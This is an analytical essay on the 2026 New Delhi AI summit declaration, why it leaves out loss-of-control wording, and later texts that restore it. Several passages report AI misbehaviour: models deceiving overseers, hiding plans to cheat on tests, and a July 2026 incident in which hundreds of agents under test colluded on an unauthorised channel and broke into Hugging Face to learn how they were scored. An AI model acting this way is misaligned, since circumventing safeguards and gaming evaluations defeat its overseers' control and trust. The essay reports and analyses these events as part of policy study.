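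### What the Trusted AI Commons is

The Commons is a planned online repository. According to CPPR, it would hold evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for reducing bias, instruments for auditing AI systems, and frameworks for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Anyone may use the tools, but the designers had poorer countries in mind. CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to buy an AI system and needs to check whether it treats people fairly.

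The Commons is a "federated" repository, meaning that it connects tools that contributors can keep in different places. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers supply the content. Countries choose the tools that suit their own rules, and nobody checks whether they use them. At the end of February, DGA Group noted that the Commons had not yet opened to the public.

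The new name dropped the word "safety", but the project's content seems to have changed little. The OECD invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026, some of which would help to shape the Commons. Its partners included Mozilla, the French company Mistral AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The OECD still asked for tools that help people measure "AI safety, security, and trustworthiness".

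It is unclear whether the Commons will help with loss of control. Tests for deception or self-replication would fit under "evaluation tools", and the British institute has experience with them. But no published description of the Commons mentions such tests, and the examples all concern ordinary uses of AI. A ministry checking whether a benefits system discriminates needs quite different tools from a laboratory checking whether its newest model would resist being switched off.

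CPPR reports that 22 countries and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, had endorsed the Commons by February. The countries included Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and Nigeria, which is not on the list for the declaration. The United States did not endorse the Commons, although it joined a statement recognising that others were developing the project, under a name without "safety" in it.

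### The claim of external pressure

DGA Group is the main source for the claim that India faced outside pressure. Its briefing says certain provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure". As evidence, it cites the absence from the declaration of the word "inclusivity", which was central to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and the renaming of the AI Safety Commons "during negotiations".

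The briefing names no government and cites no negotiator, and the word "appear" suggests that DGA Group was inferring pressure from the result. Such firms talk to officials, so it may have known more than it published. But no published first-hand account confirms the claim or describes a request to remove "safety".

Singh and colleagues at the research centre Carnegie India give a different account. They write that the proposal for an AI Safety Commons reflected India's continued interest in safety, "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". If that is right, no one needed to press India very hard to leave the word out. India could have given it up in exchange for a signature, or omitted it in advance because it could guess who would object.

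The dropped words suggest American influence. American negotiators in Paris reportedly disliked "inclusive", among other terms, and American officials had publicly attacked both "safety" and "global governance". Washington may have asked for the changes, or Indian drafters may have anticipated its objections. The drafts that could show which happened are not public.

### Why Washington signed

No American official has explained the endorsement on the record. The most likely reason is that the text omits nearly everything American negotiators reportedly objected to a year earlier.

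| Reported American objection in Paris | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|
| "Inclusive" | Absent |
| "Sustainable" | Absent; "resilient" and "efficient" appear instead |
| International frameworks | One "voluntary and non-binding framework", on access to AI resources |
| Multilateralism | Absent; "multistakeholder" appears instead |
| The United Nations | Absent |
| AI's environmental impact | AI's "growing demands" on energy and natural resources |
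| Existential risk | Absent |

Energy is the only subject that remains, and the declaration's response is to make AI systems more efficient, which no technology company would oppose. The preamble also promises respect for "national sovereignty". The text contains almost everything American officials could have wanted, except an explicit attack on regulation.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the new names were much more than "cosmetic". He said the UN's dialogue on AI governance, for example, still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

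Kratsios mainly argued that "focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks" makes markets less competitive, protects companies that are already dominant, and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. In Paris, Vice President Vance had made the point about dominant companies. The point about developing countries was better suited to New Delhi, where many delegates cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.

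Kratsios did not say which risks were speculative. The only "risk-focused obsessions" he named in the speech were climate and equity. He never mentioned loss of control, though it is an obvious candidate because the evidence for it comes mostly from experiments and theory. He used the word "control" four times, each time to describe people or institutions controlling technology, whether tyrants, bureaucracies, or a country keeping its own data.

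Kratsios was blunter about global governance, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also warned countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". Critics would describe the declaration, which the United States had just joined, as one of those efforts.

Yet parts of the speech are close to the declaration, which the United States endorsed. Kratsios said that "policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest" are needed to earn people's trust, while the declaration refers to "appropriate policy frameworks" that promote the public interest. Kratsios also announced work on "industry-led" standards for AI agents, and the declaration includes recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures". The draft of 10 February already contained these phrases, so India did not take them from the speech. American negotiators may have suggested them earlier, or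 both sides may have used the ordinary language of technology policy.

The declaration's call for secure, trustworthy and robust AI also suited the American sales pitch. In much of his speech, Kratsios offered to sell chips, data centres and models to other countries, with financing from American agencies and volunteers from a new Tech Corps. He promoted "trusted AI systems" and praised American products for their robustness and security.

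The United States and India also signed a bilateral declaration on 20 February, promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as quoted by Free Malaysia Today. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure semiconductor supplies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described this as a sign of warmer relations after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign the host's declaration would have soured the occasion without benefiting the United States. France had offered the Americans nothing comparable in Paris and had kept the wording they disliked.

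Observers disagreed about what the American endorsement meant. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggested that it might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told the news agency AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and not one that protects the public. The text supports Kak's reading, because the declaration contains no requests or requirements for companies. The Brookings reading is about future conduct, and the American absence from the Trusted AI Commons is evidence against it.

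### The EU, Britain and China

The EU also endorsed the declaration, but DGA Group writes that it was "reportedly withholding support" for some of the summit's other outputs because they duplicated existing UN mechanisms. DGA Group does not identify those outputs or the source of the report. The objection would be consistent with the EU's position in Paris, where it had just endorsed a UN dialogue and scientific panel, but an objection to duplication is not evidence that the EU fought for safety wording.

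The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) described the endorsement as part of "strengthening global AI governance". The declaration does not contain the word "governance", and the American delegation in New Delhi rejected the idea. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who endorsed the declaration for the EU, told an Indian audience that the "safety, security of society can't be ignored", according to the headline of NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026). The Commission evidently still cared about safety, but no public document shows that it asked for the word "safety" in the declaration.

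Britain's endorsement is harder to explain, and Britain has published no statement explaining it. The New Delhi text addresses neither of the two objections Britain raised in Paris. It has no passage on global governance, and the "security in AI systems" it recognises is software security, not national security.

The American position had changed since Paris. Britain and the United States both refused to sign in 2025 and both signed in 2026, as one would expect if Britain was following the United States. But two summits are weak evidence of a pattern, and Britain had its own reasons to stay on good terms with India. It may also have stopped expecting much from summit declarations.

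British officials put their effort elsewhere. Their government endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, and the AI Security Institute helped gather tools for it. Before the summit, Britain also released a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the report discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The 2026 declaration no longer covered thresholds.

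China kept a low profile. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led a smaller delegation than the one China sent to Paris, and IAPS notes that the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Chen called for deeper cooperation on global AI governance and praised open-source AI, both established Chinese positions. No report of his remarks mentions the declaration's treatment of safety or control. China, like the EU, then endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "governance".

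China has now endorsed three of the four main summit texts, all but the Seoul ministers' statement. The reported remarks of Chinese officials in New Delhi do not show whether the control wording was the reason China did not endorse that statement.

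## Why India's organisers put access and use ahead of loss of control

As host, India was responsible for drafting the New Delhi declaration, so its organisers' priorities probably shaped the text more than any other government's comments did. Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the government's IndiaAI Mission and a lead organiser, described those priorities in an interview with a journalist the week before the summit. Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group, did so in an interview in June. Neither explained why the declaration omits loss of control, so any explanation has to be inferred from what they said about existential risk and safety in general.

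### The organisers' case

In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a Carnegie India podcast, Ravindran objected mainly to starting the conversation with existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. He said the topic was fine for people who do not rely on AI for basic services, but the Global South, a loose name for the world's developing countries, had a huge opportunity to use AI to improve health care, schooling and government services. He thought that opening with "By the way, there is a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" was the wrong way to frame the subject there. He wanted countries to encourage deployment and work out the necessary safeguards as it happened.

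Abhishek Singh said in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that the risks were still there, giving Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example, but said that in the two years before the New Delhi summit "the worst has not come true". He said that the safety and security of frontier models would "remain on the table", though his main goals were to promote innovation, present India as the world's provider of AI services, and widen access to computing power, data and algorithms.

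Indian leaders had made similar arguments since the Paris summit. In February 2025 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the technology ministry, told reporters that the "focus has to be primarily on innovation, and regulation currently is secondary", according to The Wire. He welcomed the summit as a "re-balancing" of the approach to AI. Prime Minister Modi said at the summit that governance should address risks but was "not just about managing risks and rivalries". In New Delhi a year later, Modi proposed "glass-box" safety rules to make AI accountable and respect for countries' control of their data, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance" that balanced innovation with equity, according to DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

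These officials ranked loss of control below other priorities, but none said it was impossible, and several mentioned risk without being pressed. Abhishek Singh's argument for that ranking is the weaker of the two, because two quiet years provide little evidence about models that nobody had built yet, and the Seoul ministers had been writing about what future models might do. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

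Ravindran's argument depends heavily on his figure of one in a million. If the danger were that small, a health minister with too few doctors could reasonably ignore it. But Ravindran gave no source for the figure and probably meant it as a caricature. The scientists who advised the earlier summits had found no agreed way to estimate the likelihood of losing control.

### How much of the summit dealt with safety

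Ravindran also denied that the summit had neglected safety. He estimated that "more than 60 percent" of its events and discussions concerned "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". He thought all of these contributed to safe development. He did not describe a count of sessions or a method for sorting them. The podcast's written summary states the figure more firmly and lists "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", leaving out access.

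That omission matters because critics thought access to AI had displaced safety. A session on cheaper computing power for African universities would count towards the 60 percent. The figure could therefore be accurate even if very few sessions dealt with dangerous models, so it doesn't show whether the critics were right.

Outside observers partly support Ravindran. IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance specialists, reported in its *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that there was much more emphasis on global cooperation and shared tools than the writer had expected, almost like a return to Bletchley. Brookings, however, concluded that the summit had moved the global agenda from "AI safety" towards adoption and development. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that delegates had discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors "with greater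 urgency than ever", but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

### Whether developing countries face different risks

The organisers had better support for their claim that earlier summits had paid too little attention to developing countries. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter from the UN's trade and development body, describes international AI governance as fragmented and dominated by rich countries, while most developing countries have a large stake in AI but little influence over it. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that holding so many AI meetings has itself pushed these countries' priorities aside, and presents the New Delhi summit as a correction.

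People who work on AI safety made much the same complaint to Transformer. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said the field had "not done a good job" of bringing in the Global South. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said mainstream discussions of safety had not adequately included the Global South's expertise or circumstances.

Some of the risks differ between rich and developing countries. Ravindran said developing countries lack the datasets and benchmarks they need to test AI systems for local use. A medical chatbot that gives sound advice in English may give poor advice in a language with little training data, and a patient with no doctor nearby is less likely to catch the mistake. Rich countries have a milder version of this problem, so it would be unlikely to come first at a summit in London or Paris.

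The risk from loss of control does not depend on where people live. A model that copied itself without permission could run on any suitable computer it reached. If it disrupted banks or power grids, Indian ones would be no safer than American ones. India would also have less say than the United States over the model before it escaped control. The United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune, and Transformer describes nearly everyone else as an "AI taker".

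The best objection to the organisers' case is that countries that import AI arguably have more reason than exporters to want wording on loss of control. An importing country cannot inspect the laboratory where a company trains a model, or order the company to stop. It has to rely on whatever the company and its home government choose to do. An international text that names the hazard is one of the few ways such a country can put its concern on record. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, told the summit that every organisation using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He was worried about foreign suppliers withdrawing their services, but depending on a foreign supplier is also a problem when a system needs to be switched off.

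Ravindran accepted that dependence was a problem and said he had no good answer to it. He suggested that India should try to join the two leading countries if it could, or use access to its large market as leverage. He expected governments, more than companies, to decide who gets the most capable models, so India would have to negotiate with other countries. His reply addresses bargaining power but does not explain why 90 countries, most of them importers, should leave the hazard out of a text they were negotiating anyway.

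Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative offered Transformer a more practical defence of the omission, although she was not speaking for India. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI. Velasco and her co-authors had proposed that a small group of leading countries and companies handle advanced AI while a broader group worked on its public benefits. The proposal suits detailed talks about a particular model's behaviour, but it is much easier to agree on a general sentence, as India, Kenya and Nigeria all did in Seoul.

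### Whether naming a hazard slows adoption

Ravindran thought an exclusive focus on safety "might have been a little counterproductive" in the Global South. The worry is reasonable, because a government that hears mostly about catastrophe may delay a useful health programme or pass rules that only large foreign companies can afford to follow. But his objection was to an exclusive focus, and a declaration can address loss of control without one. The Seoul ministers' statement covered evasion of oversight in one paragraph and gave much of the rest to innovation and inclusivity.

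There is no sign that such a paragraph harmed India, where AI adoption continued quickly after the government endorsed it in May 2024. The Press Information Bureau reports that nearly 90 percent of Indian start-ups use AI in some form, and Anthropic said at the summit that India had become its second-largest market. This is weak evidence, since few entrepreneurs read summit declarations and nobody knows how fast adoption would have been otherwise. Still, anyone who thinks that naming the hazard does harm should be able to give an example.

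The organisers' idea of trust also counts against putting access and use ahead of loss of control. Ravindran said that AI should be safe and that people should also see it as safe. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that safety had to be fundamental to India's plans if people were to trust AI, and gave the example of a service that advises small farmers on pests and crops. A farmer who loses a harvest to bad advice is unlikely to ask again. That example concerns ordinary reliability, though, and gives little reason to think that farmers would avoid such a service because a declaration leaves out self-copying models.

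Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article for the Indian nationalist weekly Organiser, argues that shifting the focus from harms to benefits made broad agreement possible. Kulkarni compares 91 endorsers in New Delhi with 29 at Bletchley, 11 in Seoul and 60 in Paris. But the Seoul figure is for the leaders' declaration, which did not mention loss of control. The ministers' statement, which did, had 28 endorsers, including the EU. The guest list limited the Bletchley figure, since every country attending agreed to that text. The comparison is stronger in that India obtained both American and Chinese signatures, after Paris had failed to get the American one.

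### The working group and its guidance note

Brazil and Japan co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group with Ravindran. The group included countries and international organisations but no companies. Ravindran said he had expected the co-chairs to have different priorities, but they agreed from the start that regulation should not stifle adoption. They discussed wording and mechanisms but "did not have a single disagreement" about what the group's documents should focus on.

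Brazil may have been less content with the summit as a whole, judging by the title of Tech Policy Press's *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*. At the leaders' plenary, Brazil warned against domination by a few technology companies and called for governance based at the UN, according to Digital Watch. The declaration mentions neither the UN nor governance. Ravindran was describing only the working group, so both accounts can be true.

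In a video message for the summit, Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and for minimising its risks (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *ＡＩインパクト・サミット 高市総理発言案（ビデオメッセージ）*, 2026). The declaration kept "secure" and "trustworthy" but dropped "safe", and Japan is an unlikely source of that change given Takaichi's wording.

The group produced the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on AI governance. The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each government. Before the summit, Transformer had described it as a "global governance framework for AI", with few details. By June, Ravindran was stressing that it was neither a framework nor a policy document that a country could simply adopt. He said that almost none of the supporting countries would have endorsed a prescriptive text.

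The note began as a base document that borrowed principles from India's own AI governance guidelines, which another committee under Ravindran had drafted. It then went through several rounds of discussion. Ravindran said its topics included capacity building and the supply of computing power, as well as regulation. He wanted it to focus as much on helping governments use AI as on restraining them.

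According to both Kulkarni and the podcast, 22 countries endorsed the note. CPPR gives the same number for the Commons. Countries probably endorsed the two together, because the declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs treats the note as part of the Commons ("its voluntary guidance note").

The note lists issues for national policies, and no country had to act on it, so it would have been an easy place to name loss of control. Neither Ravindran nor Kulkarni mentions loss of control when describing the note, but their descriptions are too general to rule it out, and the declaration doesn't describe the note's contents. Even if the note does name loss of control, fewer than a quarter of the countries behind the declaration endorsed the note, so it could not replace wording in the declaration's main text.

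### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, two days before the declaration came out. Four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, signed alongside the foreign companies, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

The two promises concerned usage data and testing in more languages. According to Kulkarni, the companies' anonymised findings on how people use AI are due by the next summit. Abhishek Singh had wanted companies to share usage data with governments, much as Anthropic already published its own, so that ministries could see which skills to teach. For the language testing, companies agreed to work with local groups on datasets for languages that have few. The South Centre says companies would report progress through existing channels such as the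 Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7.

Ravindran said the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight". Even so, two companies he did not name declined to sign, which he said had sidetracked the process.

He defended the usage data, arguing that nobody can tell which issues deserve worry without measuring first. The Seoul ministers had used similar reasoning when they asked for more data on highly capable agents, but the two kinds of data are useful for different things. Usage data could show that Indian accountants have started delegating tax returns to AI, which a labour ministry would find useful. It would not normally show whether the model would deceive an overseer or resist correction, because detecting that requires tests designed for the purpose.

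Ravindran would not accept such a sharp division, since he counts job displacement as a safety issue. He argued that if a company replaces people with AI that is not ready to work independently, the result is unsafe. That is a sensible use of "safety", and it shows how a summit could discuss safety at length without discussing loss of control.

Testing in more languages is somewhat closer to the older safety agenda, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. But the published aim of the testing was to make AI more useful and reliable across cultures. Stuart Russell told Fortune that having any commitments at all was "a good sign", and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements on safety.

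### The complaint that the agenda was too broad

Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer before the summit that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would advise the organisers to push one or two of their seven themes. When Transformer put the complaint about focus to Abhishek Singh, he replied, "I don't know why people would say that," and defended the agenda as "wide and comprehensive".

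Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) treats the earlier summits' agendas as too narrow and welcomes New Delhi's attention to development, while recording doubts about how much the summit would change. The New Delhi agenda was deliberately broad, and many governments wanted it to be. That breadth explains why negotiators had less time for any one subject, but not why the declaration lacks wording on loss of control, since a sentence on it would have fitted in the existing section on security and trust.

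### Ravindran's remarks in June

In June 2026, Nidhi Singh, the podcast's host, asked whether governance frameworks were keeping pace with the changing risks. She mentioned models that could find software vulnerabilities by themselves and exploit them in several steps. She said the picture had shifted in the months since the summit, and Ravindran corrected "months" to "weeks".

He compared the new capabilities to "black swan events", surprises that look predictable only afterwards. He was especially concerned that freely downloadable models seemed to be acquiring similar abilities, because nobody could easily restrict them. But he thought defenders could use the same tools to fix software before attackers broke into it. He expected some disruption and then a "new equilibrium" in which developers would routinely test all code this way.

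Ravindran was talking about cyber attacks, in which a person usually directs the model, and did not say that the summit should have named loss of control. But the subjects are connected, because the scientific report prepared for Seoul had listed exploiting software vulnerabilities among the abilities that could make loss of control more likely. In the same conversation, he said AI was not ready to act independently and might not be in his lifetime. That is hard to reconcile with his alarm about models that carry out multi-step attacks on their own, unless he meant independence in a much broader sense.

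He remained sceptical of the older vocabulary, and when asked for the most overused term in AI safety, he named "existential risk", tied with "explainability". He also rejected the idea that existential risk should be solved before wider social harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, because there were enough researchers to study everything. That is a good argument for covering both, and an equally good argument against a declaration that covered only one.

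India's government became more willing to name frontier risks after the summit. *AI協力に関する日印共同声明（概要）*, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of a later joint statement with India, says the two countries recognised that frontier AI's cyber abilities help defenders but also create a risk of misuse. In July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI governance must preserve human oversight, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He said the New Delhi summit had reflected this principle, although the word "oversight" does not appear in its declaration. He also said developing countries must first close their "glaring capacity gaps" to take a meaningful part. In September, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, again asked for greater inclusion of the Global South while other leaders sought oversight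 of frontier AI, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026).

### What changed after Seoul

India's endorsement of the Seoul ministers' statement shows that it was willing to accept strong loss-of-control wording, but there is no evidence that it had asked for it. Britain and South Korea wrote the 2024 draft, whereas India chose what to put in the 2026 one, so India's position may have changed less than the two texts suggest.

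The American position had also changed. The Biden administration had endorsed the Seoul statement, but the Trump administration disliked talk of safety and had refused to sign in Paris. India wanted many signatories, including the United States. Krishnan's remarks show that India had already settled on innovation over regulation a year before the summit, so American pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have made India less willing to include anything that could deter a signatory.

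Scientific findings do not explain the change. Experiments published since Seoul had added to the evidence that models sometimes deceive their overseers, and no Indian official cited research suggesting that loss of control was less likely than previously thought.

### Whether India blocked the wording

India most likely never proposed wording on loss of control. To block such wording, India would have had to refuse another government's request, and no draft, leak or interview records one. The closest thing to direct testimony is from Singh and colleagues, who write that India did not push for "safety" in the declaration. But they were not writing from inside the negotiations, and "safety" is much broader than loss of control.

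Renaming the summit's projects did not remove any loss-of-control wording from the declaration, because none of the original names referred to AI escaping or deceiving its overseers.

On the present evidence, India left loss of control out of its draft because it had other priorities, and no other government is known to have tried to put it back. A draft from January 2026, or governments' comments on it, could overturn this conclusion. If they showed that Britain or the EU asked for the Seoul language and India refused, it would be accurate to say that India blocked it.

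## Official texts outside the summits that name loss of control

The EU, China, France, Britain and Japan all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and all of them have issued or signed other texts since 2024 that name loss of control. Those texts suggest that these governments still believed in the hazard, even though nobody has reported any government trying to put loss of control back into India's draft. There is much less evidence about the United States and India.

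### Definitions in the scientific reports and the EU's code

Researchers led by Yoshua Bengio have published two full editions of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The January 2025 edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, describes loss of control as AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A year later, the researchers changed the last part of the definition to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

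The change affects borderline cases. Under the 2025 wording, a situation would count if nobody could see a way to regain control, even if somebody found one later. The 2026 wording also covers a situation where everyone knows how to regain control but doing so would be ruinous, such as switching off most of the world's data centres. Neither wording covers a model that misbehaves for a few hours until an engineer stops it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* favours this high threshold because it reserves emergency planning for risks that could be catastrophic.

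The EU set a lower bar in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. In the code, loss of control means the risks that arise once people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Because of the word "reliably", a model that usually obeys a shutdown command but sometimes ignores it could qualify. The code's possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. The Seoul ministers had listed deception and self-replication among the ways a model might evade oversight. When the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had no wording on loss of control, its own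 code was already more detailed on the subject than any summit text.

The scientists were more cautious than the regulators about the evidence. The 2025 report gives two requirements for the loss-of-control scenarios that experts usually discuss. Some future AI systems would need capabilities well beyond those of the time, and some would have to use those capabilities to undermine control, either by design or because of a technical fault. The Seoul ministers had treated either one as enough for a severe risk. The two positions are compatible, since it makes sense to worry when only one requirement has been met.

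By February 2026, there was more evidence on both requirements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capabilities that could undermine human control had improved in testing environments. Experiments had also found models that could tell a test from real use, and models that learned to hide their plans to cheat on tests. The scientists still thought there was "insufficient evidence" to determine whether such behaviour would lead to loss of control as models improved.

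They also found it hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before governments should require safeguards. Governments had let their Seoul promise on risk thresholds lapse, but the scientific report suggests they would have struggled to keep it anyway, at least for loss of control.

Neither edition is a statement of government policy. Thirty governments, including those of the United States, China and India, nominated advisers for the interim version. They evidently thought the subject deserved expert attention, but nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to what the scientists wrote.

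### The Singapore Consensus

The same caution applies to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting on 26 April. More than 100 participants from 11 countries worked on it, including government representatives, but it presents points of agreement among researchers. It draws on the scientific report and on research plans from the British institute, the American standards agency NIST, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of its three parts is about control, meaning monitoring AI systems and intervening after deployment, which is closer to human oversight than to a warning about AI escaping it.

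Singapore organised a second meeting in May 2026, three months after the New Delhi summit. It aimed to encourage investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with what AI systems can do, according to the Singapore AI safety institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Staff of the EU's AI Office, the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the Shanghai AI Lab were among the contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

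The contributors also include Abhishek Aggarwal of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the ministry behind the New Delhi summit. One official on a long list is weak evidence of India's position, but it does suggest that the ministry was comfortable with the word "safety" in a research document soon after endorsing a declaration without it.

### The July 2026 break-in and the call for control

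In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

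The incident probably falls short of the scientists' 2026 definition, since nobody has reported that OpenAI found it extremely costly or impossible to regain control. It fits the Seoul statement much better, because the ministers had listed "safeguard circumvention" as a way for a model to evade oversight, and here a large group of agents got round the barriers OpenAI had put between them. The incident also weakened Anne Bouverot's argument that there was no current evidence of AI escaping human control. Abhishek Singh could still say that "the worst has not come true", but his argument was weaker too, because the incident ended the two quiet years he was relying on.

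Two months later, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They wrote that they had recently seen "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access". They did not mention OpenAI or Hugging Face, but the description closely fits the July break-in.

The call never uses the phrase "loss of control". Its main principle, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", would on its own put it on the middle step of the scale. The sentence about AI systems getting round safeguards moves it to the top step, because the leaders describe AI defeating the people testing it. They describe this as something that had already happened, whereas the Seoul ministers wrote about models' potential.

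The leaders also asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model. They asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The proposal brings back thresholds, which were missing from the two previous summit texts, but again doesn't specify where they should be.

The signatories listed on 21 September were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 the next day. Another country may have joined by then, or the higher figure may count Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. Von der Leyen had already called for "pacing" frontier AI models five days earlier, according to a Euronews headline (*Von der Leyen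 calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

The EU had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as had at least eight of the 20 countries: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Their leaders evidently saw no conflict between the February text, which omitted loss of control, and the September text, which was almost entirely about it.

Turkey endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, did not endorse the Paris or New Delhi texts, and then signed the September call. Of these five texts, it has supported exactly the three that name loss of control. This may be a coincidence, as no Turkish official is on record explaining any of these choices.

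The September list did not include the United States, China or any past or future summit host (Britain, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland). The call was still open for endorsement, so a country's absence on the first day does not mean it refused.

### France and the Paris Call of November 2026

France changed course on 9 November 2026, when President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace with about 50 participants, many of them on video. The meeting produced a short text usually known as the Paris Call. The Élysée published it that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the same text.

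The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Britain had built the Bletchley agenda around the same two groups of risks, and France had left both out of its summit statement in February 2025.

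Macron hinted at the reason in a post on the day of the meeting. He wrote that AI was advancing very fast and that this brings real risks to collective security, as we have already seen ("on l'a déjà vu"). That sounds like a reference to the summer's incidents, though he didn't name one. Hugging Face, the target of the July attack, and OpenAI, its source, both signed the text.

The signatories credited earlier work, namely the companies' Seoul commitments, the G7, a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September and the leaders' call for control. They did not mention the Bletchley or New Delhi summits, or the Paris summit, which France, one of the signatories, had hosted.

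The verbs vary in strength. Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to" the common framework, which is firmer than the Seoul ministers' "acknowledge the necessity". On sharing information about "AI control incidents", they only "recognize the value" of improving the existing arrangements. Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. A company cannot promise to shut down a model it no longer controls, so the commitment does not cover a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers.

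Press and official accounts differ on who signed, most importantly on whether the United Kingdom did. The Dutch government lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its list of companies includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. The Dutch list is better evidence because it comes from a government that signed, and Stanciuc may have used an earlier version.

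If the Dutch list is right, at least five of the nine countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration: Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands. Britain's signature also fits its later aim of taking international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports. The G20's main AI text of 2026, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, was agreed in North Carolina on 2 September. It begins with productivity, competitiveness and a "new era of industry", which suggests that it had other priorities.

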